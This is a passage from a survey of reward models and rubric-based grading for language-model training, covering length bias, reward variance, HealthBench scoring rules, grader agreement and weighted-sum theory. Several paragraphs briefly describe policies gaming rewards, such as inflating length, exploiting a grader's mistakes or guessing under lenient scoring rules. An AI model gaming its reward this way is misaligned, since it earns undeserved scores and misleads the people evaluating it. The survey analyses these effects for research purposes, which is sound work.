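The size of a gap between two scores is also hard to interpret. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, but the formula for the trained policy uses the size of the gaps, which the Bradley-Terry model derives from how consistently people choose one answer over another. If 95% of annotators reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the mistake lowers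 its score by about 3 points. A wrong dose is far more serious, but if fewer people notice it and only 60% reject the answer, it lowers the score by only 0.4 points. A 60–40 split also gives a gap of 0.4 whether everyone has a slight preference or two groups strongly disagree.

A comparison records a choice, and developers infer quality from it, sometimes indirectly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) used three public datasets. Only one of them, WebGPT, contains comparisons that annotators were asked to make. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on a technical forum, and upvotes may partly reflect who posted first. In RLCD, a program generated the rejected answers by adding instructions such as a request for unhelpful output, and it labelled the pairs accordingly, without anyone choosing between them. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random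 error in the fitted scores, but it does not correct a systematic difference between what people choose and what is good.

### Length and other features that earn reward

In all three datasets, the longer answer was preferred somewhat more often than not. This may be reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. To find out how much of the improvement from training came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin. If training had made answers better at a given length, most of the gain would have appeared within the bins.

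They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length and gave the most reward at a fixed target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
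| Win rate against the untrained policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the untrained policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The length-only formula did about as well as the learned reward on every dataset. The win rates come from language models standing in for human judges, and these models may favour long answers. That bias cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy gave longer answers than the length-only training did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages mere repetition, so a policy rewarded for length learns to write more descriptive answers.

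In WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer in only 56% of pairs, but the reward model amplified this slight imbalance. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. The model had low confidence on most of its training pairs, and its confident predictions, whether right or wrong, tended to favor the longer answer.

One remedy for length bias is to discard pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained with it wrote much shorter answers, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

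Later work has reduced length bias without getting rid of it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Its own method performed best of those tested, but lowered the correlation only to 0.47. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens, with similar or better gains in quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept the length much more stable.

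Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against longer answers. Fein and colleagues took school maths problems and paired an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several of the newest models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt also reduced the accuracy of the five models by 22.6% on average. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as other surface features that can affect the reward.

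Correcting one of these features can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a recent reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score for each token in the answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Runs without the penalty kept the original factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had measured enough other features to rule out such a side effect.

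### Accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. The Stack result suggests that accuracy can be misleading, since the less accurate reward model trained the better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen even without a bias such as length.

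Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable if its score is above the policy's current average and less probable if it is below. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Even if this ranking is perfect, the scores are so close to the average that training hardly changes the policy. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same ranking and the same accuracy, but their variance is 2,500 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

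To test this, they used ArmoRM as a *gold reward*, a stronger score that stands in for the target. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers, and put all rewards on a common scale. The model trained only on the policy's answers was 66% accurate on such answers, and its rewards had a variance of 0.63. The model trained only on a standard dataset was 59% accurate on the policy's answers and 76% accurate on the standard ones, with a variance of 0.31. They made a sixth model by compressing the gold reward, which kept every ranking correct but lowered the variance to 0.11.

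The sixth model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass on the standard dataset, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of answers) had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation comes from very few models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so it does not show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. Variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves at first, while accuracy matters more for how much it can eventually improve.

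Variance also depends on the policy, because answers that are common for one language model may be rare for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and its own score rose fastest during training, but the gold reward did not. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

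Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. A policy trained on correct scores may then settle on the mediocre answer first and stay there for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives that answer a very low score prevents this. The researchers then trained four language models with 13 reward models each and adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

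Benchmarks for reward models have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse trained policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, in which a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four for most of the 1,865 prompts. The best model scored 84% overall, but only 66% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Scores on this benchmark track best-of-n results well but are less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the trained policy can be much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests for the preferences of individual users, claims that its scores correlate considerably better with results in both uses than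 those of other benchmarks.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict and that had similar accuracy on several benchmarks. It used each one to train the same language model in the same way. The language model's performance on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following kept improving with one reward model and collapsed with the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no sign of the collapse.

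## Rubrics and how graders score them

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, each worth a number of points. A *grader*, either a person or a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and a formula turns these decisions into a score. Unlike a reward model's features, each criterion is a sentence that people can read and dispute.

Some rubrics use the same general criteria for every answer, such as conciseness. Many recent ones are specific to a single question, so answers about chest pain and about a rash have different rubrics. Subject experts or a language model write them, often working from a good answer.

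### HealthBench

The main medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health between a language model and a user, either a layperson or a health professional. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the system under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

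Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, but physicians also jointly validated 34 *consensus criteria* that recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria used, 85% were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print criteria for an emergency. A user reports that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. These are the verdicts on a reply from their own company's medical assistant:

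| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Met |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | Not met |

For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer has the fault. The first two criteria form a three-step scale. An answer gains 10 points for an early call for help, gains none for a late one, and loses 10 for leaving it out. Physicians can express degrees of quality this way even though every verdict is yes or no.

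HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, a language model. It reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. Each criterion takes a separate request, so the study of Google's summaries needed 41,180 requests.

The score is the net points divided by the sum of the positive points. On these four criteria, the reply has −10 + 7 = −3 points out of a possible 25, for a score of −0.12. HealthBench then averages the scores of all conversations. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

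### Two scoring rules

Two rules are common for combining a rubric's penalties with its positive points. Suppose a rubric has three merits worth 10, 5 and 5 points and one fault worth −8.

- Rule A divides the net points by the positive points, here 20, and raises any negative result to zero.
- Rule B also gives credit for each fault the answer avoids, and divides by the sum of all the weights without their signs, here 28.

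| Answer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Meets only the first criterion and avoids the fault | 10/20 = 0.50 | 18/28 = 0.64 |
| Meets only the first criterion and has the fault | 2/20 = 0.10 | 10/28 = 0.36 |
| Is empty | 0 | 8/28 = 0.29 |
| Has the fault and nothing else | 0 | 0 |

Rule B gives the same result as rewriting the fault as a merit, "avoids this mistake", worth 8 points, so the score doesn't depend on which wording the rubric's author chose. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in finance and law, mentions this advantage. It uses a version of Rule A for the overall results. For results by category, such as legal accuracy, it uses Rule B, because the criteria in one category may all be penalties, and Rule A would then divide by zero.

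If an answer has N net points, Rule A gives N/20 and Rule B gives (N + 8)/28. Both rules rank answers to the same question identically as long as N is positive, but they differ when N is negative. Under Rule A, an answer with only the fault scores 0, the same as an empty answer, so a system that expects to earn no points loses nothing by guessing. For example, if a guess has an even chance of earning 5 points or incurring the penalty, its average score under Rule A is 0.125, compared with 0 for an empty answer. Under Rule B, the guess averages 0.23, which is lower than the 0.29 for an empty answer.

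Rule A therefore encourages a system to attempt an answer, while Rule B encourages it to hold back when it is unsure. Because holding back can be unsafe in medicine, the rubric's author can penalize omissions. An empty reply to the haemophilia question would incur the 10-point penalty for not directing the user to emergency help, and would score 0 under both rules.

The incentive to guess also depends on whether negative scores become zero before or after averaging. HealthBench and PRBench raise only the average over all answers to zero, so the guess averages (0.25 − 0.40)/2 = −0.075, which is worse than silence. For training, by contrast, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard reward as a version of Rule A that raises each negative score to zero separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Rule B as its training reward. A score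 of 0.6 can mean different things under the two rules, especially if the rubric has large penalties. If the penalties add up to as much as the merits, an empty answer that avoids them all scores 0.5 under Rule B.

### HealthBench Professional

In 2026, several of HealthBench's creators published HealthBench Professional, which covers only questions that clinicians ask in their work. It is much smaller, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. That is about two criteria per conversation instead of ten, so the verdict on a single criterion can decide much of an answer's score. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. The benchmark also has a score that adjusts for length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses because length can influence automated grading.

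Because there are so few criteria, many combine several requirements. Some award full points if the answer does "at least one of the following", others only if it does "all of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split these into separate criteria with equal shares of the points and had the same grader mark the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered the average score by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting the "all" criteria raised it by 19. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered the scores of six language models by 0.6 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking under two different graders.

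This shows that the score depends on how the rubric's author groups the requirements, even when every verdict is correct. The original scoring may still be right, since a physician who lists four suitable drugs may well think that naming one is enough.

### Weights in a tree

For longer tasks, a rubric can have several levels. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) test whether an AI system can reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing and running its own code. For each of 20 papers, they worked with an original author to divide the task into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller parts, until an expert could check each part in less than 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 smallest parts, called leaves, in total. The AI system does not see the rubric.

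Each part has a weight relative to the others in its group. The grader passes or fails every leaf, and each higher part receives the weighted average of the parts directly below it, up to the top of the tree. If a leaf has half the weight in its group, and the group has a quarter of the weight at the top level, the leaf accounts for one eighth of the final score.

The final score is still a weighted sum of the leaves, but adding leaves to one branch does not increase that branch's share of the score. In a flat list, an author who writes six criteria about dosage and one about side effects, each worth 5 points, makes dosage count six times as much as side effects, perhaps without meaning to.

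PaperBench has three types of leaf, which check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. A cheaper version of the benchmark uses only the first type. For OpenAI's model o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so code that looks correct is a fairly weak sign that a replication will succeed.

### How often graders agree

To test the HealthBench grader, physicians judged 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one consensus criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Since 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, most of these disagreements were ties.

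These disagreements limit how well any grader can do, because when two physicians differ, a grader can match only one of them. If every case had two physicians, the best possible grader would match about 89% of their verdicts, which is the 77.5% where they agree plus half of the remaining 22.5%.

The physicians judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, so a grader that always returned "met" would match 77% of their verdicts. HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*, the average of one score for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. Each score depends on how many of the physicians' verdicts of that type the grader finds and how many of its own are right. Always returning "met" would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 when it repeated the test on 3,000 cases. Physicians compared with each other score between 0.57 and 0.73,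 depending on the type of conversation.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria 15.8%, while the rest was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was unclear, but in only 13% of cases where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, about the same as where nothing was uncertain. More complete conversations might reduce disagreement, though missing or unclear information explains only about 3% of it. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement arises because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments.

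Other benchmarks report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if graders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Akyürek and colleagues used it for experts in finance and law. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared financial analysts with language models on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) compared human and model graders on 200 verdicts about answers to Brazilian university entrance exams.

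| Source | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.589 | 0.535 to 0.605 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.622 | 0.694 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.820 | 0.640 to 0.690 |

The model graders do about as well as people, or better, where people often disagree. On the exam answers, where people agree most, the models do clearly worse, although 200 verdicts is a small sample. So when human agreement is low, matching it is weak evidence of good judgement. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas think this was probably because the models were more consistent, not because they had better judgement.

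Agreement between models is even less informative. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer wording of the criteria made model graders agree more with each other, but not with people. Model graders can also be too lenient, as in *BLUEX v2*, or too strict, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Leniency is a particular problem in training because a system can learn to earn points it doesn't deserve.

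Model graders agree with people somewhat more when verdicts are simpler. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the macro F1 between models and people was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. Some of that gap is expected, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two.

### Rubrics as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a language model rather than only to test it. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers, and had stronger language models write a rubric for each question.

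One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Under the rubric, an answer earns 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, with fewer points for the remaining criteria.

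During training, the language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a grader's scores served as the rewards. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of getting a score:

- In *explicit aggregation*, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula computes the weighted average. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a typical mistake had a weight of 0.9, so this works like Rule B.
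- In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a grader's ratings without a rubric. Using one general rubric for every question worked less well.

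In a further experiment, they trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubrics in this table used implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
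| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. A language model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful for training as those written by people, which matters because expert time is expensive.

The HealthBench gains may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. If the trained model had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes, its test score would have risen too. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, so its smaller gain is better evidence of real improvement.

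Explicit aggregation is more work for the grader. The medical rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, so grading 16 answers takes about 120 verdicts, compared with 16 ratings for implicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights hard to tune. But a single rating doesn't show which criteria the answer failed or how much each one counted, and the grader may weigh the same criterion differently from one answer to the next.

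### Rubrics compared with reward models

Explicit rubrics are much easier to inspect than reward models. If an answer loses 10 points, a developer can find the criterion responsible, read it and correct it. But a neural network still judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and its reasons may be as hard to check as a reward model's.

Reward models and rubrics also require work at different stages. A reward model needs thousands of comparisons for training, but can then score any answer in one step. A rubric usually requires new criteria for every question and a verdict on each criterion for every answer. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. OpenAI's model o3-mini does it for about $66 and agrees with human verdicts about 83% of the time.

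A reward model scores every part of an answer, though not always sensibly, whereas a rubric covers only what its author thought of. A false statement therefore doesn't lower a rubric score unless it affects one of the criteria. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used model-written rubrics to score pairs of correct and false medical answers. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer scored higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

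Somebody usually has to choose the weights in a rubric, whereas training comparisons determine those in a reward model. For each criterion, the experts who wrote the PRBench rubrics first picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range, such as 8 to 10. This was meant to make the weights more consistent. Developers can also learn weights from preference data, derive them from correlations between criteria, or adjust them during training, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes.

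It isn't clear how much the exact weights matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Experts also check weights less often than criteria. Independent experts approved 93.9% of the PRBench criteria as well constructed, accurate and relevant, but they did not judge how many points each criterion should be worth.

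## The weighted sum and its weights

Experts can choose good weights for a rubric only if some set of weights expresses what they care about. For some targets no such set exists, because how much one feature matters depends on another.

### When a sum can represent the target

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the main theorem on this question in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed it into a practical test in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The condition is *mutual preferential independence*. Suppose someone ranks the possible combinations of some of the features while the others are held fixed. The features are mutually preferentially independent if the ranking never depends on the values of the fixed features, whichever features are ranked.

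If at least three features matter, and they vary continuously without sudden jumps in preference, there is a sum that ranks all the options the way the person does:

value = v₁(f₁) + v₂(f₂) + ... + vₙ(fₙ)

Each v is a scale for a single feature. Shannon's formula and most rubrics are special cases in which each v multiplies the feature by a fixed weight. For yes-or-no criteria, the condition is still necessary but not always sufficient.

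Medical answers can easily violate it. Suppose a rubric rewards an answer for a correct diagnosis, the correct dose for the condition it names, and clear writing. If the diagnosis is right, a correct dose is better than a wrong one. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient doesn't need the drug, so a correct dose is worth nothing and may even do more harm than a wrong one. The dose therefore needs a positive weight in the first case and a weight of zero or less in the second, but a weighted sum gives it the same weight in both.

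Trade-offs between features can depend on other features too. A reader may accept a longer answer in exchange for one more caveat, but not if the caveat delays the advice to call an ambulance. Writing a separate rubric for each question lets the weights vary with the question, but doesn't help when two features of the same answer interact.

A weighted sum can still rank answers correctly when their qualities interact in certain ways. If an answer's value is its accuracy times its clarity, each matters more when the other is high, but the logarithm of the product is the sum of their logarithms and gives the same ranking. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, but training also depends on the gaps between scores, which change when we take logarithms.

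### Compensation and the alternatives

Even when the features are independent, a sum allows *compensation*, in which points from one feature make up for a failure on another. This is often what people want. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares two applicants to graduate school, one with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would let the second applicant's better grades offset the lower exam score.

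Suppose a medical rubric has one vital criterion worth 10 points, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and ten easy criteria worth 2 points each. An answer that misses the vital criterion but meets all the others scores 20/30. An answer that meets the vital criterion and three easy ones scores 16/30. It would have to meet six easy ones to beat the first answer, even though the vital criterion is worth five times as much as any other.

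A weight of more than 20 would solve this, much as Shannon's weight of 200 does for the king. With a weight of 21, the vital criterion is worth 21/41 of the score and the others together are worth 20/41. But then more than half of the score depends on a single verdict, and each easy criterion moves the score by only 5 percentage points.

The rubric's author can also change the aggregation rule:

- A *threshold* sets the score to zero unless the answer meets the vital criterion.
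- A *conjunctive group* earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group.
- A *prerequisite graph* records which criteria depend on which, and reduces the credit for a criterion if the answer fails one that it depends on.

| Rule | Misses the vital criterion, meets all ten easy ones | Meets the vital criterion and three easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Threshold on the vital criterion | 0 | 0.53 |
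| All eleven criteria in one group | 0 | 0 |
| Graph that keeps 20% of dependent credit | 0.13 | 0.53 |

A threshold increases the effect of grading errors on the score. If the grader wrongly fails the second answer on the vital criterion, the answer's score drops to 0.20 under the weighted sum but to 0 under the threshold.

Conjunctive groups discard a lot of information. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and an answer gets credit only if it meets all the criteria for its task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 33.2%. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same. Large groups are also sensitive to grading errors. A grader that wrongly fails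 2% of the criteria that answers meet would reject about 23% of perfect answers. In training, if no answer meets every criterion in a group, the group gives all answers the same score and the policy learns nothing from it.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed a prerequisite graph for training. A language model reads each rubric in advance and marks the dependencies. The grader then gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the answer meets it. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is:

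q = p × (q₀ + (1 − q₀) × λ)

Here q₀ is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. If the dose scores 0.9, the diagnosis scores 0.2 and the link is strong, the dose's score falls to 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32. They set λ to 0 where one criterion decides whether another applies. For example, the penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

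Lv and colleagues trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changing only the aggregation rule, and tested them on medical conversations, writing and law. The average scores were 66.4 and 66.6 with a weighted sum, and 72.6 and 73.9 with the graph. A strict version of the graph, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, scored 64.0 and 64.1, lower than the weighted sum. They attribute this to uncertain verdicts, which can make an answer lose credit it deserves.

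Under HealthBench's official procedure, which uses a plain sum, models trained with the graph scored 61.5 on average, compared with 55.2 for those trained with the sum. The graph's advantage therefore doesn't come from using the same rule in training and testing. A simpler method, which writes each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it and then adds up the points as usual, gave about half of the improvement.

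However, the graph has to be right. When the researchers connected criteria at random, the HealthBench score fell slightly below that of the plain sum. Two annotators checked 180 links and found 91.7% of them valid, but nobody measured how many links were missing. The graph also withholds some credit that answers deserve. In human-labelled cases where the prerequisite held, it kept 65% of the credit, compared with 23% for the strict version. It cannot represent alternatives either, such as when an answer needs to name only one of two drugs.

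### Stated and effective weights

A criterion's *stated weight* is the number of points printed next to it. Its *effective weight* is its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much the answers differ on that criterion. If every answer meets a criterion worth 10 points, every score rises by 10 and the ranking stays the same.

If a share p of the answers meet a yes-or-no criterion worth w points, the points awarded for it have a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). A 3-point criterion that half the answers meet therefore does more to separate them than a 10-point criterion that 99% meet, because its standard deviation is 1.5 rather than 1.0.

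Effective weights change when the policy changes. If the base policy always gives an emergency warning, the criterion for that warning has no effect on the ranking when training begins. But if the developer deletes the criterion for that reason, the policy can later stop giving the warning without lowering its score.

The units of a feature matter too. Adding the raw numbers for Dawes's two applicants gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the exam. If we rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 over the ranges that Dawes gives for viable applicants (500 to 800 and 3.0 to 4.0), the totals become 1.13 and 1.30, and the second applicant ranks higher.

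Features that move together also gain influence. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition, and there was a debate about which bullet to choose. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. Dawes recounts that the city council and all the other parties accepted the resulting choice of bullet. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so with equal weights, what the two risks had in common had about twice the influence of stopping effectiveness.

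### Why equal weights often predict well

Dawes collected studies in which equal weights often predicted at least as well as weights fitted to data. This table gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes in each study. The fitted weights come from regression, and their correlations are for cases that were not used to fit them.

| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
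|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, with judges in Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges in Oregon | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 3 visual features | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

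Dawes and Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative. On average, the random weights predicted about as well as weights derived from the judges' own decisions.

One reason is that moderate changes in the weights have little effect on a sum. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Another reason is that fitted weights pick up noise from the sample. Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a blog post, explains that equal weights are biased but have no variance, because they don't depend on the data. Dawes puts the minimum for regression at 15 or 20 cases per feature. The psychosis study, where fitted weights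 clearly won, had 78 cases per feature, while the study of student grades had 9.

The ellipse study shows that a sum can predict well even when the features interact. The experimenters computed the values as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for size, eccentricity and greyness, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum still correlated at 0.97 with these values, because an increase in any feature always raised the value. In a medical answer, by contrast, getting the dose right does not always make the answer better if the diagnosis is wrong.

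Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argues that using equal weights loses little accuracy even if we know the correct ones. With standardised variables, a wrong weight reduces the share of variance explained by the square of the error. If the correct weight for a single feature is 0.9 and we use 0.8, we explain 1% less of the variance. Wainer then considers k uncorrelated features whose correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gives them all a weight of 0.5. The average squared error is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. Wainer's paper has k/96 because the proof leaves out a factor of two.

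For three features the loss is still modest, at about 6% of the variance. But the theorem hardly applies to more than three, because the squares of the correct weights cannot sum to more than 1 when the features are uncorrelated. Wainer's claim that the theorem holds under "very general circumstances" is therefore too strong, and the results Dawes collected are better evidence for equal weights.

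Both arguments assume that we know the direction of each feature, that all features are on a common scale, and that no features work against each other. In rubrics, completeness and brevity often work against each other. Wainer's theorem also assumes that no feature matters more than three times as much as another. Gunjal and colleagues lost nothing by removing the importance labels from their rubrics, which fits the pattern Dawes describes. But a score can be accurate on average and still miss rare failures. If only one answer in a hundred leaves out a vital warning, a score that ignores the warning can still correlate well with quality.

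### When people try to raise the score

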